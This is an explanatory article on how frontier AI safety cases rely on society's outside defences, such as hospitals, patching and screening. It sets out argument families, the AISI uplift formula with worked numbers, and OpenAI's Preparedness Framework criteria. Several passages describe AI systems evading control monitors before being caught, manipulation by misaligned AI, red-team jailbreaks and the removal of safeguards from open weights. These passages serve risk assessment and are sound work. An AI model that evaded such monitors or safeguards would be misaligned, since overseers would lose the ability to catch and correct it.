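# Societal resilience claims in safety cases for frontier AI

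## Safety cases and the defences outside the AI system

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting where people will use it. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and other industries, including aviation, railways and offshore energy, also adopted it. Since 2024, researchers and companies have been adapting it to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. A developer writes the case before a major decision, typically whether to release a model. A reviewer then checks it, and a board or regulator decides.

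Most of a safety case covers what the model can do, what it refuses to do, and what its developer monitors. But whether a release leads to harm also depends on people who have no part in the safety case. A criminal with a capable AI model still has to get past patched software and wary office staff, and may be prosecuted. If someone starts an outbreak, disease surveillance, hospitals and vaccines can limit the harm. Downstream defences like these are measures outside the developer's system that reduce harm once a capability is available to users or attackers. A resilience claim is a premise in a safety case that relies on such a defence, explicitly or implicitly. The name comes from societal resilience, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as society's ability to withstand and absorb shocks and harms, then recover and adapt.

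*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives define what "safe enough" means. In the paper's illustration, a risk is unacceptable if the system has a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Arguments connect the objectives to the evidence, which may be test results or expert reports. The scope sets out the conditions under which the safety case holds, including its assumptions. Reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise, and a record of good procedure is not enough, because a safety case has to be about outcomes. Resilience claims can therefore be part of a safety case. If the objective is that fewer than 1,000 people die, a vaccine stockpile is as relevant as a filter on the model's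 answers.

### Four families of argument

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sorted the arguments a developer can make into four families. They introduced them by asking why a robber won't steal a diamond. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute later built on the list.

In an inability argument, a developer claims that the AI system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed. For example, the developer might show that a model cannot open an account on an online job marketplace, and infer that it could not earn money and keep itself running on the internet.

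In a control argument, the developer grants that the system could do harm without restrictions, and points to the restrictions that stop it. For example, a second model might check every output and block anything that looks like a step towards a weapon.

In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that its model knows enough to help a poisoner but reliably follows the rule against doing so, whatever tricks users try.

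Finally, a deference argument relies on AI advisers' assertion that another AI system is safe. These advisers must have proved trustworthy, and their judgement must be at least as good as that of human experts.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through the families in this order as models improve. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) explains why this would happen with AI systems that manipulate people. Inability and control arguments both require the system's capabilities to be below some threshold, so both will eventually fail for sufficiently advanced systems. The paper concludes that developers will then have to show trustworthiness. Clymer and colleagues think that doing so conservatively for advanced systems will probably require fundamental research advances. A developer whose model is too capable for inability and control arguments, but who cannot yet show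 that it is trustworthy, has an obvious motive to look for reassurance outside the system.

### Avoidance, defence and remedy

The diamond analogy ends with the theft. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) covers what happens afterwards, using a causal chain with five links: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Its running example is spear phishing, which means sending messages tailored to trick a particular person into giving away access. A company trains a general-purpose model (development) and makes it available (diffusion). A cybercriminal uses it to automate writing phishing messages (use). The messages work, and he reaches sensitive files at an arms manufacturer (initial harm). He sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and more people die (impact).

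Developers and regulators can act on the first two links, for instance by training a model to resist misuse or by releasing it in stages. Bernardi and colleagues call these steps capability-modifying interventions. They use "adaptation" for steps later in the chain, which reduce the expected harm without changing which capabilities exist or how far they have spread. Adaptation has three forms.

Avoidance makes the harmful use harder to attempt or less worthwhile. The arms manufacturer can keep its staff's names and contact details off the internet, and the state can threaten phishers with credible punishment. Writers on military strategy call these deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment, respectively. Defence lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds. The firm trains its staff, installs tools that warn of suspicious messages, and lets only a few employees open the most sensitive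 files, each time with a colleague's approval. Remedy limits the harm once an attempt has succeeded. The firm can plant false documents among the real ones. Governments can discourage people with the relevant know-how from working for the foreign buyer, because stolen documents are often of little use without it. Backup generators at hospitals might be a remedy for an attack on a power grid.

The three forms affect how often people try, how often they succeed, and how much harm a success causes. Which form a measure takes depends on what the analyst calls the initial harm. Restricting access to the secret files is a defence if the harm begins when the criminal reads them, but a remedy if it begins when he logs in to any employee's account. Bernardi and colleagues accept this freedom and advise settling on one harm of interest before labelling the rest. This advice matters more in a safety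 case than in a brainstorm, because a developer who applies the labels inconsistently can count the same measure twice, as reducing both the chance of success and the size of the harm.

Bernardi and colleagues wrote their framework to help society prepare for capabilities that nobody would be able to hold back, not to help developers justify releases. As an example of falling costs, they cite an estimate that the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and a claim by the company Mosaic two years later to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. In their paper, safety cases are one source of early information that helps society adapt, whereas a developer making a resilience claim relies on that adaptation to support the safety case. The paper offers some support for such claims, arguing that a society which adapts well can enjoy more of the benefits of dual-use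 capabilities without unacceptable risk, and that adaptation could make the open release of models less harmful. If that is right, a release could be acceptable in a resilient society even if it would be reckless in a fragile one, and the safety case should reflect that difference.

### Where a resilience claim could enter

Clymer and colleagues build a complete safety case in six steps:

1. Define the "macrosystem" and the deployment decision.
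2. Specify unacceptable outcomes, by breaking "no catastrophe" down into concrete events.
3. Justify deployment assumptions, meaning claims that do not depend on how the AI systems behave.
4. Divide the macrosystem into subsystems, such as one model together with the classifier that monitors it.
5. Assess the risk that a subsystem causes an unacceptable outcome on its own.
6. Assess the risk that subsystems do so in combination.

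The macrosystem is everything the developer deploys: models, other software, and people such as the contractors who review flagged outputs. Users, online services and physical infrastructure lie outside it, in what Clymer and colleagues call the deployment setting. Hospitals and software maintainers are therefore part of the setting, and the developer cannot redesign them or switch them off. Steps 4 to 6 analyse only the macrosystem.

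Assumptions about outside defences enter a safety case least visibly through the words "any realistic setting" in an inability argument. Strictly, inability does not depend on defences, since an infant cannot steal even an unguarded diamond. In practice, the tests used to show inability can depend on them. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through an inability argument for cyberattacks. Each of its risk models combines an attacker, a method and a target, and the targets range from hardened national infrastructure to poorly defended systems. In the branch the paper develops, the developer claims that the model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. The evidence comes from puzzles in which the solver looks for a string of text hidden in a computer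 system. These puzzles support the claim only if they predict how much the model would help that attacker in a realistic setting. If they imitate well-maintained systems but the actual water utility runs old, unpatched software, the model can fail the test and still be useful to the attacker. The inability claim would then depend on an unstated assumption that real systems are patched.

Another branch of the template makes an explicit resilience claim. Goemans and colleagues separate conventional cyberattacks from novel ones, which nobody can test for in advance. For novel attacks, the developer relies on monitoring after release, partly by government authorities, specialised third parties and the centres through which companies share threat information. The developer also promises to revise the safety case if monitoring finds a problem, and to take the system offline quickly in an emergency.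 Goemans and colleagues name two ways this could fail. Harm could occur faster than anyone can notice and react, especially where people run their own copies of an open model, and developers have strong incentives not to shut down their own product. They leave both problems for a fuller safety case to solve. The whole template is labelled "inability", although this branch does not depend on any inability of the model.

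Defences outside the AI system seem to fit better under control arguments, but only as Clymer and colleagues describe those arguments in their summary. There, control arguments depend on "environmental measures", which would include a DNA-synthesis company screening its orders. The detailed treatment limits these to measures "put in place by the developer". This restriction matters because a control argument requires the developer to keep the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) secure, since a thief could run the model with the controls removed. Downstream defences don't depend on that security, and they matter most once the weights are no longer secure.

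The method of measurement is also hard to stretch. To test controls, a red team of mock attackers finds the best available strategies for evading them, and the developer records how often the system succeeds with these strategies and how often the controls catch it. Suppose the developer withdraws all its systems as soon as it catches one attempt. If attempts are independent of one another, the chance that a success comes before a catch is

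$$\frac{P(\text{succeeds})}{P(\text{caught}) + P(\text{succeeds})}$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 9% chance of being caught, an AI system has a 10% chance of succeeding before it is caught. Clymer and colleagues warn that attempts are not really independent, since a system that fails unnoticed may learn from the failure. A developer can estimate these chances by running trials on its own monitoring software, but it cannot stage realistic attacks on a country's hospitals. And if a utility stops an intrusion and tells no one, the developer does not withdraw the system, so the attempt does not count as "caught" in the formula.

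Resilience claims fit better in step 3, the deployment assumptions. One of the examples Clymer and colleagues give is already a prediction about outsiders, namely that companies with permission to modify the model will obey the terms of service. "Hospitals hold four weeks' supply of the antidote" could be listed beside it, and an auditor could check the stock. Buhl and colleagues likewise place assumptions in the scope of a safety case, where reviewers should ask whether they are reasonable. But many useful resilience claims are not independent of the AI. Even if a software vendor issues fixes within thirty days, whether they arrive before attackers strike also depends on how quickly the model helps attackers find the flaw. A developer who simply assumes the fixes will arrive in time has skipped the part of the analysis that concerns its own product. Such claims also become outdated. Feakins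 and colleagues stress that a safety case should run from the start of development until the system is retired, and a hospital can let its stock run down during that time without informing an AI company.

In step 2, the developer says which outcomes are unacceptable. Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe as large-scale devastation "of a specified severity", for example billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 deaths, and an attack would kill 1,500 people without prompt treatment and 700 with it. Good hospitals would then remove the attack from the safety case, even though it would still kill 700 people. It is reasonable to count the hospitals when assessing risk. Feakins and colleagues point out that safety engineers routinely reduce risk by lowering either its likelihood or its severity, but they object to the cut-off itself, asking whether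 something is a hazard only when the damage reaches billions of dollars, and who decides. Clymer and colleagues offer a partial answer in civil aviation's risk matrix, which combines five levels of severity with five of likelihood and tolerates less probability as the harm gets worse. On such a scale, better treatment would move the attack to a less severe level with a higher limit on probability, and the developer would still have to show that the risk stays within that limit.

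### Whether resilience claims form a fifth family

The best argument for a fifth family is that a developer who relies on a remedy concedes so much: that the model can help an attacker, that no control stopped it, that it did help, and that the attack worked. In the analogy, the owner is relying on insurance after the diamond is gone. The existing four families all concern the AI system or the restrictions on it. The evidence for a remedy is also different, consisting of patching records, emergency drills and medical stockpiles, which no evaluation of the model can replace. The list of four is also open to additions. Clymer and colleagues discuss arguments from incentives in an appendix, and Buhl and colleagues remark in a footnote that safety cases may need arguments not closely tied to capabilities, for instance about the diffuse effects of widespread use.

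*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the engineering background for this view. Bloomfield and Rushby, who have both worked for decades on the assurance of critical systems, argue that it makes no sense to discuss safety apart from an environment, because all the hazards are there. The US aviation regulator, for example, certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but approves software only as part of a particular function in a particular aeroplane. They worry that AI assurance draws the boundaries of the system too narrowly. They recommend a model of dependability with four states: the system works normally, is in error, has failed with minimal loss, or has failed with real loss. Engineers plan how to recover even from the last. They also think assurance cases that address resilience could be useful, but they do not propose a new family of arguments for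 it.

One reason not to treat resilience as a fifth family of arguments is that a family should be able to support a conclusion on its own. Clymer and colleagues rate the maximum strength of each kind of argument, and "strong" means that it could by itself bring catastrophic risk below the acceptable level. They give inability and control arguments that rating. It is hard to name a downstream defence that would earn it for a model able to give serious help with an engineered pandemic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats resilience as one more layer, added so that society does not depend too heavily on any single measure, and describes present efforts as "uneven and largely untested". Resilience claims also have little in common with one another. For example, fear of prison works before an attack and a vaccine works after it, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

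The objection about strength is more persuasive. In most safety cases, a resilience claim is a premise about the deployment setting. It changes the likelihood or severity of an outcome, and another argument must address the remaining risk. The case should still state the claim separately, with its own evidence and a list of ways it could fail, because otherwise it becomes an unstated assumption in the design of a test or the wording of a threshold.

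Models whose weights anyone can download are the exception. Nobody can monitor all the copies or recall them, and Bernardi and colleagues note that small teams can cheaply remove many of the safeguards. If such a model is also too capable for an inability argument, its developer can cite little besides downstream defences. The whole safety case then depends on the resilience claim, whatever one calls it, and the disagreement over labels is really about whether that could ever be good enough.

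### Two questions for every resilience claim

Leaving such defences out would distort a developer's risk estimate, since attacks happen in a world with police and hospitals. An estimate of uplift (the risk with the AI system minus the risk without it) has to assume something about these defences in both terms. Whether a developer may count them probably depends on the harm. Bloomfield and Rushby separate harms from which a society can recover without intolerable loss from those it cannot undo, such as the loss of secret information. By that standard, the arms manufacturer's staff training may be worth counting, while most defences that act after the theft are worth little. They also distinguish resilience to events that engineers planned for from resilience to events beyond the plan, which they consider much harder to achieve. A good record against ordinary phishing is evidence only that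 a defence can handle the kinds of attack its designers expected.

In established safety practice, Feakins and colleagues explain, a "risk owner" or duty holder decides whether to accept the residual risk or spend more on reducing it. Under the British rule that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable, the owner may stop only when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. An AI developer can own the risk that remains in its model, but it has no evident authority to accept risk on behalf of a hospital, and the hospital may not know that anyone is relying on it. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) repeats the argument that each party tends to invest too little in resilience because the benefits are so widely spread. A safety case can therefore rely on a defence that everyone assumes is in place but no one has paid for, and if it fails, the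 developer, the hospital and the government can each blame the others.

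## How society's defences enter a quantitative misuse safety case

Deciding how far an AI developer may rely on a hospital's antidote stock requires a calculation that includes both the stock and the AI model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a calculation that can do this in May 2025, in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, written with Redwood Research (an AI safety research group), the training programme MATS and MIT. According to AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the aim is to connect tests of safeguards to decisions about deployment. The paper follows a hypothetical developer whose assistant could help a novice make a pathogen able to start a pandemic. It treats society's defences as out of scope, but its formula can include them.

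### From the top claim to a red-team test

The developer's top claim is that the assistant does not raise risk, through a given class of misuse, above a threshold T. Three claims support it:

- Only one route within the class matters. Experts study the capability tests and conclude that the assistant could not push risk over the threshold any other way.
- Risk through that route stays below T while the safeguards are in place and the developer follows its own policies.
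- The safeguards will stay in place. Part of the evidence is a judgement that nobody outside the company is likely to be both motivated and able to remove them, which would be false for a model with downloadable weights.

Most of the effort goes into showing that the risk stays below T. The developer collects requests that a novice would need answered to make a pathogen, then pays a red team to try to get the assistant to answer them despite its safeguards. Some testers are contractors with a record of breaking safeguards, who earn a flat wage plus a bonus for success. Others are members of the public in a bug bounty, who earn money only for requests they get the assistant to answer. The contractors hold no shares in the company, since a shareholder would profit from a lenient result.

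The testers can reword a request, split it into parts, and work through the list in any order. They can use the internet and other AI models, and the developer gives them the means to buy jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards) on black markets. A real novice has less freedom, because someone halfway through a laboratory protocol needs the next answer and can't skip to an easier request. The developer wants any error in the test to overstate how easily a novice could get answers.

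The result is a curve showing how long it takes to get a given number of requests past the safeguards. The developer tests account bans separately and adds the delay they cause. Safeguards therefore count as delay in the calculation. An attacker may eventually get every answer, but only after spending weeks that could have gone to laboratory work.

### The uplift model

The developer feeds this delay into a formula for the expected damage per year:

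$$R = a \cdot D \int_0^\infty p(t)\, f(t)\, dt$$

- $R$ is the risk, here in expected deaths per year.
- $a$ is the expected number of attempts per year. Anything under two weeks' work does not count as an attempt.
- $D$ is the expected damage from an attempt that succeeds.
- $t$ is the time an attacker puts into an attempt, and $f(t)$ is the probability density of that time, which describes how common short and long attempts are.
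- $p(t)$ is the probability that an attempt succeeds, given the time put in.

The integral is the average chance of success across all attempts. Suppose half the attackers give up after one month, when their chance of success is 0.001, and half persist for six months and reach 0.005. The average is 0.003.

The uplift is the difference between two such risks:

$$U = R(\text{post}) - R(\text{none})$$

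"Post" stands for a world with the assistant and its safeguards, and "none" for a world without the assistant. Each world has its own success curve, but $a$, $D$ and $f$ are the same in both, so the assistant affects risk only by changing how much an attacker can achieve in a given time.

To get the "post" curve, the developer starts with a third case, "pre", in which the assistant has no safeguards, and stretches it:

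$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

Here $r$ is a number of requests, $Q$ is the number a novice makes per day with the unguarded assistant, and $E(r)$ is the time it takes to get $r$ requests past the safeguards. A novice who makes 10 requests a day needs 10 days to make 100. If evading the safeguards for those 100 requests adds another 20 days, the attacker's chance of success after 30 days with the guarded assistant equals the chance after 10 days with the unguarded one.

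Readers who look up the paper may find $p_{\text{pre}}$ in the formula for $R(\text{none})$. This is almost certainly a slip for $p_{\text{none}}$, the separate curve the paper defines for the world without the assistant. Since safeguards can only slow an attacker down, the printed formula could never give an uplift above zero.

Of these inputs, only $E(r)$ comes from the red team. Experts on the threat supply $a$, $D$, $f$ and $p_{\text{none}}$, and they estimate $p_{\text{pre}}$ using capability tests. An expert who estimates $D$ has to imagine an outbreak and assume a particular standard of hospitals and vaccines. So the safety case already contains resilience claims, even though the developer never writes them down.

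### One month to respond

Jailbreaks improve after release, so the developer adopts three policies. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. It keeps the red team working during deployment, with some testers spending months looking for jailbreaks. If the estimate rises above the threshold, it brings the risk back below it within one month, by restricting access if nothing else works.

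The paper concedes that one month is an arbitrary choice, but supports it with a simulation. On a chosen day, someone releases a jailbreak that defeats all the safeguards, and novices who are partway through an attempt keep their progress. With the example's parameters, annualised risk takes three months to cross the threshold because making a pathogen is slow even with good advice, so a one-month response is fast enough. It would be too slow for harms that an attacker can cause within days, which the paper leaves as an open problem. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how often people try, which seems optimistic if the jailbreak is widely available online.

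The red team would notice a failing safeguard, but not an expired vaccine stock. AISI says a developer may have to revise its safety case when parts of the pathway unrelated to AI get easier. A developer that relies on a defence in its safety case would need a way to learn that the defence has weakened, and the month can't start until the developer learns this.

### Which symbol a defence moves

If a jailbreak removes the delay altogether, $E(r)$ falls to zero and the "post" curve becomes the "pre" curve. The risk then depends on how many people try, how long they keep trying, how hard the rest of the task is, and how much damage a success does. This is a realistic possibility. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people can consistently circumvent the safeguards on biochemical capabilities, and it adds societal resilience as a fourth pillar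 of its research agenda because prevention alone is not enough.

The example safety case's one remark on how societal defences would fit its model is that they would lower either the expected harm of a successful attempt or the probability that an attempt succeeds, with or without AI help. Deterrence also belongs in the formula, though the remark doesn't cover it.

| Defence | Symbol it moves | Effect on uplift |
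|---|---|---|
| Vaccines and drugs | $D$ | Falls in the same proportion as total risk |
| DNA synthesis screening | $p(t)$, with and without AI | Can fall or rise |
| Fear of prosecution | $a$ | Falls in the same proportion as total risk |
| Police who break up plots early | $f(t)$ | Depends on how much AI helps in short attempts |

The reason for the differences is visible once the formula is rearranged, with $\bar p$ for the average chance of success:

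$$U = a \cdot D \cdot (\bar p_{\text{post}} - \bar p_{\text{none}})$$

The uplift is proportional to both $a$ and $D$, so halving either one halves the uplift. A defence that acts on $p$ changes two numbers, and the uplift depends on the difference between them.

Cyber defences fit the same scheme. Patching lowers the probability that an attack succeeds, and incident response protocols, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists among resilience measures, lower the harm from each successful attack.

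A more detailed model shows how easily a defence can end up in the formula twice. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the risk that a lone attacker starts an epidemic, by multiplying six factors:

1. the number of people with the education and money to try
2. the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory
3. the share of those who would also get past practical obstacles, including screening and the police
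4. the share who would make an attempt in a given year
5. the chance that a release becomes an epidemic killing at least 10,000 people
6. the number of deaths if it does

The product is about 2,000 expected deaths a year without AI. Before any mitigation, it rises to 14,000 if AI systems can coach science graduates through both the laboratory work and the planning.

Screening belongs to the third factor and quarantine to the fifth. The sixth already includes the effect of hospitals and vaccines, because Righetti bases the death toll on natural pandemics, whose tolls reflect whatever doctors and governments did at the time. A developer who used this figure for $D$ and then reduced it to account for good hospitals would count their effect twice.

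### What a defence is worth: illustrative sums

The following numbers are invented to show how the formula behaves. Suppose there are 20 attempts a year, a success kills 50,000 people on average, and the average chance of success is 0.001 without the assistant and 0.003 with it. Then

$$U = 20 \times 50{,}000 \times (0.003 - 0.001) = 2{,}000$$

expected deaths a year. The table adds one defence at a time.

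| Illustrative case | Risk without AI | Risk with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 1,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Vaccine halves $D$ and always works | 500 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| The same vaccine works half the time | 750 | 2,250 | 1,500 |
| Police end every plot after one month | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Screening cuts success to 0.0005 without AI and 0.0027 with it | 500 | 2,700 | 2,200 |

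(The police row uses the attackers described earlier, whose chance with AI is 0.001 after one month and 0.005 after six, and assumes that the corresponding chances without AI are 0.0005 and 0.0015.)

If the developer's threshold is an uplift of 1,200, the outcome of the safety case depends on how reliable the vaccine is. The case passes if the vaccine always works and fails if it works half the time, with the break-even point at a reliability of 80%. The developer could therefore run a flawless red-team exercise and still reach the wrong conclusion by misjudging how reliable someone else's vaccine programme is.

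The uplift may also never actually be 1,500. If the vaccine fails because the stock has expired, it fails in every attack until somebody replaces the stock, so the uplift is either 1,000 or 2,000. The average is a reasonable expected value, but a regulator might prefer to know that there is an even chance of being well over the threshold.

The number of attempts a year is uncertain, as reliability is. If there are 12 attempts instead of 20, the uplift is exactly 1,200 even with no vaccine, and nobody knows the number of attempts that precisely. For people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, Righetti estimates 0.3 attempts per million people a year, with a 90% range of 0.03 to 3. This uncertainty is one reason Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative threshold for their cyber template, saying that a numerical one would suggest more rigour than anyone can currently deliver. The formula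 is more useful for finding out which assumptions a conclusion depends on than for reaching the conclusion.

### Uplift or total risk

The last row of the table looks paradoxical because screening lowers the total risk from 3,000 to 2,700, saving 300 expected lives a year, but raises the uplift from 2,000 to 2,200. Screening therefore puts a developer that was already over the threshold further over it, even though it makes society safer.

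A defence increases uplift whenever it reduces the unaided chance of success by more than the aided one (0.0005 against 0.0003 in the example). This is a realistic worry about screening, since one of the capabilities Righetti considers is coaching an attacker in how to evade it. But screening would not necessarily have this effect. If it halved both chances, it would halve the uplift too.

Total risk covers all the harm people face, but it can be unworkable as the quantity a developer's safety case must bound, because it includes harm that would occur without AI. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) puts worldwide damage from cybercrime without AI at about $500 billion a year, within a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. It compares AI's contribution with $1 billion, the damage figure in the definition of catastrophic risk in recent California and New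 York laws. If that limit applied to total risk, a developer would exceed it even without releasing a model.

Anterola and colleagues set a limit on the expected harm that AI adds, as the example safety case does. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, subtract the same product for a world without AI, and add up the results. On their central guesses, public access would add about $67 billion of harm a year, so a developer could keep the added harm below $1 billion a year only by cutting exposure to about 1.5% of what public access would create. They stress that the inputs are their own illustrative estimates, and they propose no number for biological attacks because they found the evidence too thin.

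Uplift is also the right quantity in principle for a release decision, because a developer cannot lower $R(\text{none})$ by holding its model back. As long as society's defences stay the same, the choice with the lowest uplift also has the lowest total risk. The paradox appears only when someone compares two worlds with different defences.

That comparison does matter if the developer is paying for the defence. If the company in the example funds the screening and nobody else would have, releasing the model with the screening should be compared with doing neither, which gives 2,700 − 1,000 = 1,700. This is lower than 2,000 because the company gets credit for the lives it saves. If the screening would have happened anyway, it belongs in both terms and the answer is 2,200. The danger of this rule is that a company could justify a riskier release by funding something good but unrelated. The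 company should at least have to show that the defence acts on the same attacks and would not exist without its money.

Another weakness of uplift is that it leaves out the risk added by earlier releases, which grows with each new one. Suppose three developers release models one after another, each raising the average chance of success by 0.001 and measuring uplift against the world at the time of its release. Each reports an uplift of 1,000, below the threshold of 1,200, but total risk rises from 1,000 to 4,000. Goemans and colleagues noticed a similar problem across types of risk, and their template includes a separate claim that individually acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one. Measuring every developer against the same fixed year would keep the baseline from shifting, but the last developer would then have to account for the risk added by earlier ones.

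On balance, a safety case should bound uplift, state which defences it assumes in each term, and report total risk alongside the uplift. A reader can then see whether uplift is low because the model adds little or because the baseline risk has become so high.

### When the factors move together

The example safety case assumes a fixed number of attempts a year, each independent of the others. If each attempt's chance of success and resulting damage are estimated correctly, the expected annual damage is the same whether or not the attempts are independent. But independence matters a great deal when estimating the damage in a bad year, because two simultaneous outbreaks could overwhelm hospitals that would cope with either one alone.

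Assuming a fixed number of attempts is a bigger problem. People are more likely to try something they think will work, so an assistant that raises $p$ may also raise $a$. If it led to ten more attempts a year, the uplift in the example with no added defence would be 3,500 instead of 2,000. In Righetti's model, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only science graduates' laboratory success rate rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their willingness rises to one in a million, but they exceed 100,000 if both rise. Once AI changes $a$, deterrence no longer scales the two terms equally, so it too could lower total risk while raising uplift.

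A commenter on the forum post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* made the same objection to models of this kind, that attacks might become more common if they are profitable, but added that defenders who are losing a lot of money will also improve their defences. The commenter would rather ask experts directly how much damage they expect. This avoids the multiplication in these models, but it gives a reviewer a single number without the assumptions about defences behind it. A developer should be slow to take credit for defenders improving under attack, since they improve after people have been hurt.

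Defences can also fail together. Suppose an attacker has to get past three defences, each of which stops nine attackers in ten. If the chances of passing each are independent, one attacker in a thousand gets through, but if the same skilled tenth can pass all three, one in ten does. Multiplying the probabilities is valid when each is the chance of passing a defence for those who have passed the earlier ones, and Anterola and colleagues define the probabilities for the steps of a cyberattack in this way. But they acknowledge that their model omits correlation between stages and doesn't adjust the probabilities for the attacker's skill. A capable AI assistant makes it more likely that defences fail together, because it helps the same attacker with every one.

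### When a few events do most of the damage

An average like $D$ can also obscure what kind of event a defence has to handle. Righetti compares several estimates of how many people an average epidemic kills. The estimate from a review of twentieth-century influenza pandemics is about 20 million, while most of the others fall between 1 million and 4.5 million. Excluding the rare epidemics that kill more than 100 million reduces the lower range to 0.4 million to 1.1 million.

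The effect on a resilience claim can be large. If 99 in 100 successful attacks kill 10,000 people and one kills 4 million, the average is still about the illustrative 50,000 deaths, but the largest attack accounts for four fifths of them. A vaccine stock that halves deaths in ordinary attacks but runs out in the largest one lowers the uplift only from 2,000 to about 1,800. If the stock instead halves deaths only in the largest attack, the uplift falls to just under 1,200 and the safety case passes. Evidence that a vaccine programme copes well with normal outbreaks gives almost no indication of which of these effects the developer is relying on.

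One remedy is to report a range of possible risks instead of a single figure. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) gives each factor a range of values and runs Monte Carlo simulations, which draw a value for each factor at random, multiply them, and repeat many times. The resulting range can be very wide. Righetti's estimate of 14,000 deaths a year, for example, has a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000. When Righetti asked six experts and five experienced forecasters for estimates, their uncertainty spanned about one order of magnitude for the number of people able to make an attempt, two for the yearly risk of an epidemic, and three for expected deaths. Vaccines and hospitals act on the more uncertain factors.

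A safety case can also bound the probability of a disaster instead of expected damages, and the two can change by different amounts. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* reports estimates from experts and forecasters for a scenario in which AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop elite exploits. Their median probability of a worm attack costing at least $10 billion in 2026 roughly tripled, while median expected damages rose two- to fivefold.

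The choice between these objectives can determine whether a developer gets credit for a vaccine. In the illustrative case, the chance of at least one successful attack in a year is about 2% without the assistant and 6% with it. A vaccine that cuts deaths from 50,000 to 25,000 halves the expected toll but leaves the 6% chance unchanged. If the objective caps the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people, as in the illustration by Buhl and colleagues, the vaccine earns no credit.

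## What developers' own safety frameworks assume about society's defences

How much a vaccine can count depends on the objective a developer chooses for its safety case. The large AI companies have made many such choices in advance in their safety frameworks, which are policies that list the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and the protections it requires before releasing a model that has them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) refers to society's defences at several points, usually by other names.

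OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and the second in April 2025. Under the second, OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement), each with two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" if it could open up a new route to severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards even during development. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

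An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or a designee, decides and accepts any residual risk. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

### Remedy as a test of scope

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
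2. Measurable: tests can closely follow the capability.
3. Severe: the harm reaches the level defined above.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: the harms are either "immediately felt, or are inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate".

Under the last criterion, whether a harm is in scope depends partly on whether society can repair the damage. Because the criterion is worded with "or", a harm fails it only if it is both slow and remediable, as some invented cases show.

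| Harm | Felt at once? | Feasible remedy? | Meets the criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack that blacks out a city with backup power | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Slow epidemic with no vaccine or treatment | No | No | Yes |
| Slow epidemic with enough vaccine in stock | No | Yes | No |

A remedy can have a much larger effect under the fifth criterion than in the uplift formula. In the formula, a vaccine that halves deaths halves the uplift. Under the criterion, a remedy that counts as feasible can take a capability off the tracked list, which also removes the thresholds and required safeguards for that capability.

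This credit also rests on weak evidence. OpenAI commits to finding a way to measure how well each of its own safeguards works and to setting a minimum level for each. It makes no such commitment for remedies, and it doesn't specify who must be able to carry them out or whether they must already exist. A drug that a good laboratory could develop within a year is feasible in one sense, but it would be useless to anyone infected in the first month.

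Some test of this kind is reasonable, since a company can't track everything and harms that people can undo are less urgent. OpenAI also reviews its list periodically and when it learns something significant, so it could add a capability back if a remedy turned out to be poor. But the test requires a yes or no answer, even though harms can be remedied to different degrees.

OpenAI also cites outside defences in explaining why it moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to its "research categories", which it studies but does not formally track. It points to the difficulty of getting fissile material and specialised equipment, and to the legal controls on both information and equipment. Governments largely maintain these obstacles. OpenAI's stated conclusion, however, is about measurement, namely that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. OpenAI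 does not rely on the obstacles alone, since it still trains its models to refuse requests for help with such weapons.

### What the biology and cybersecurity entries presuppose

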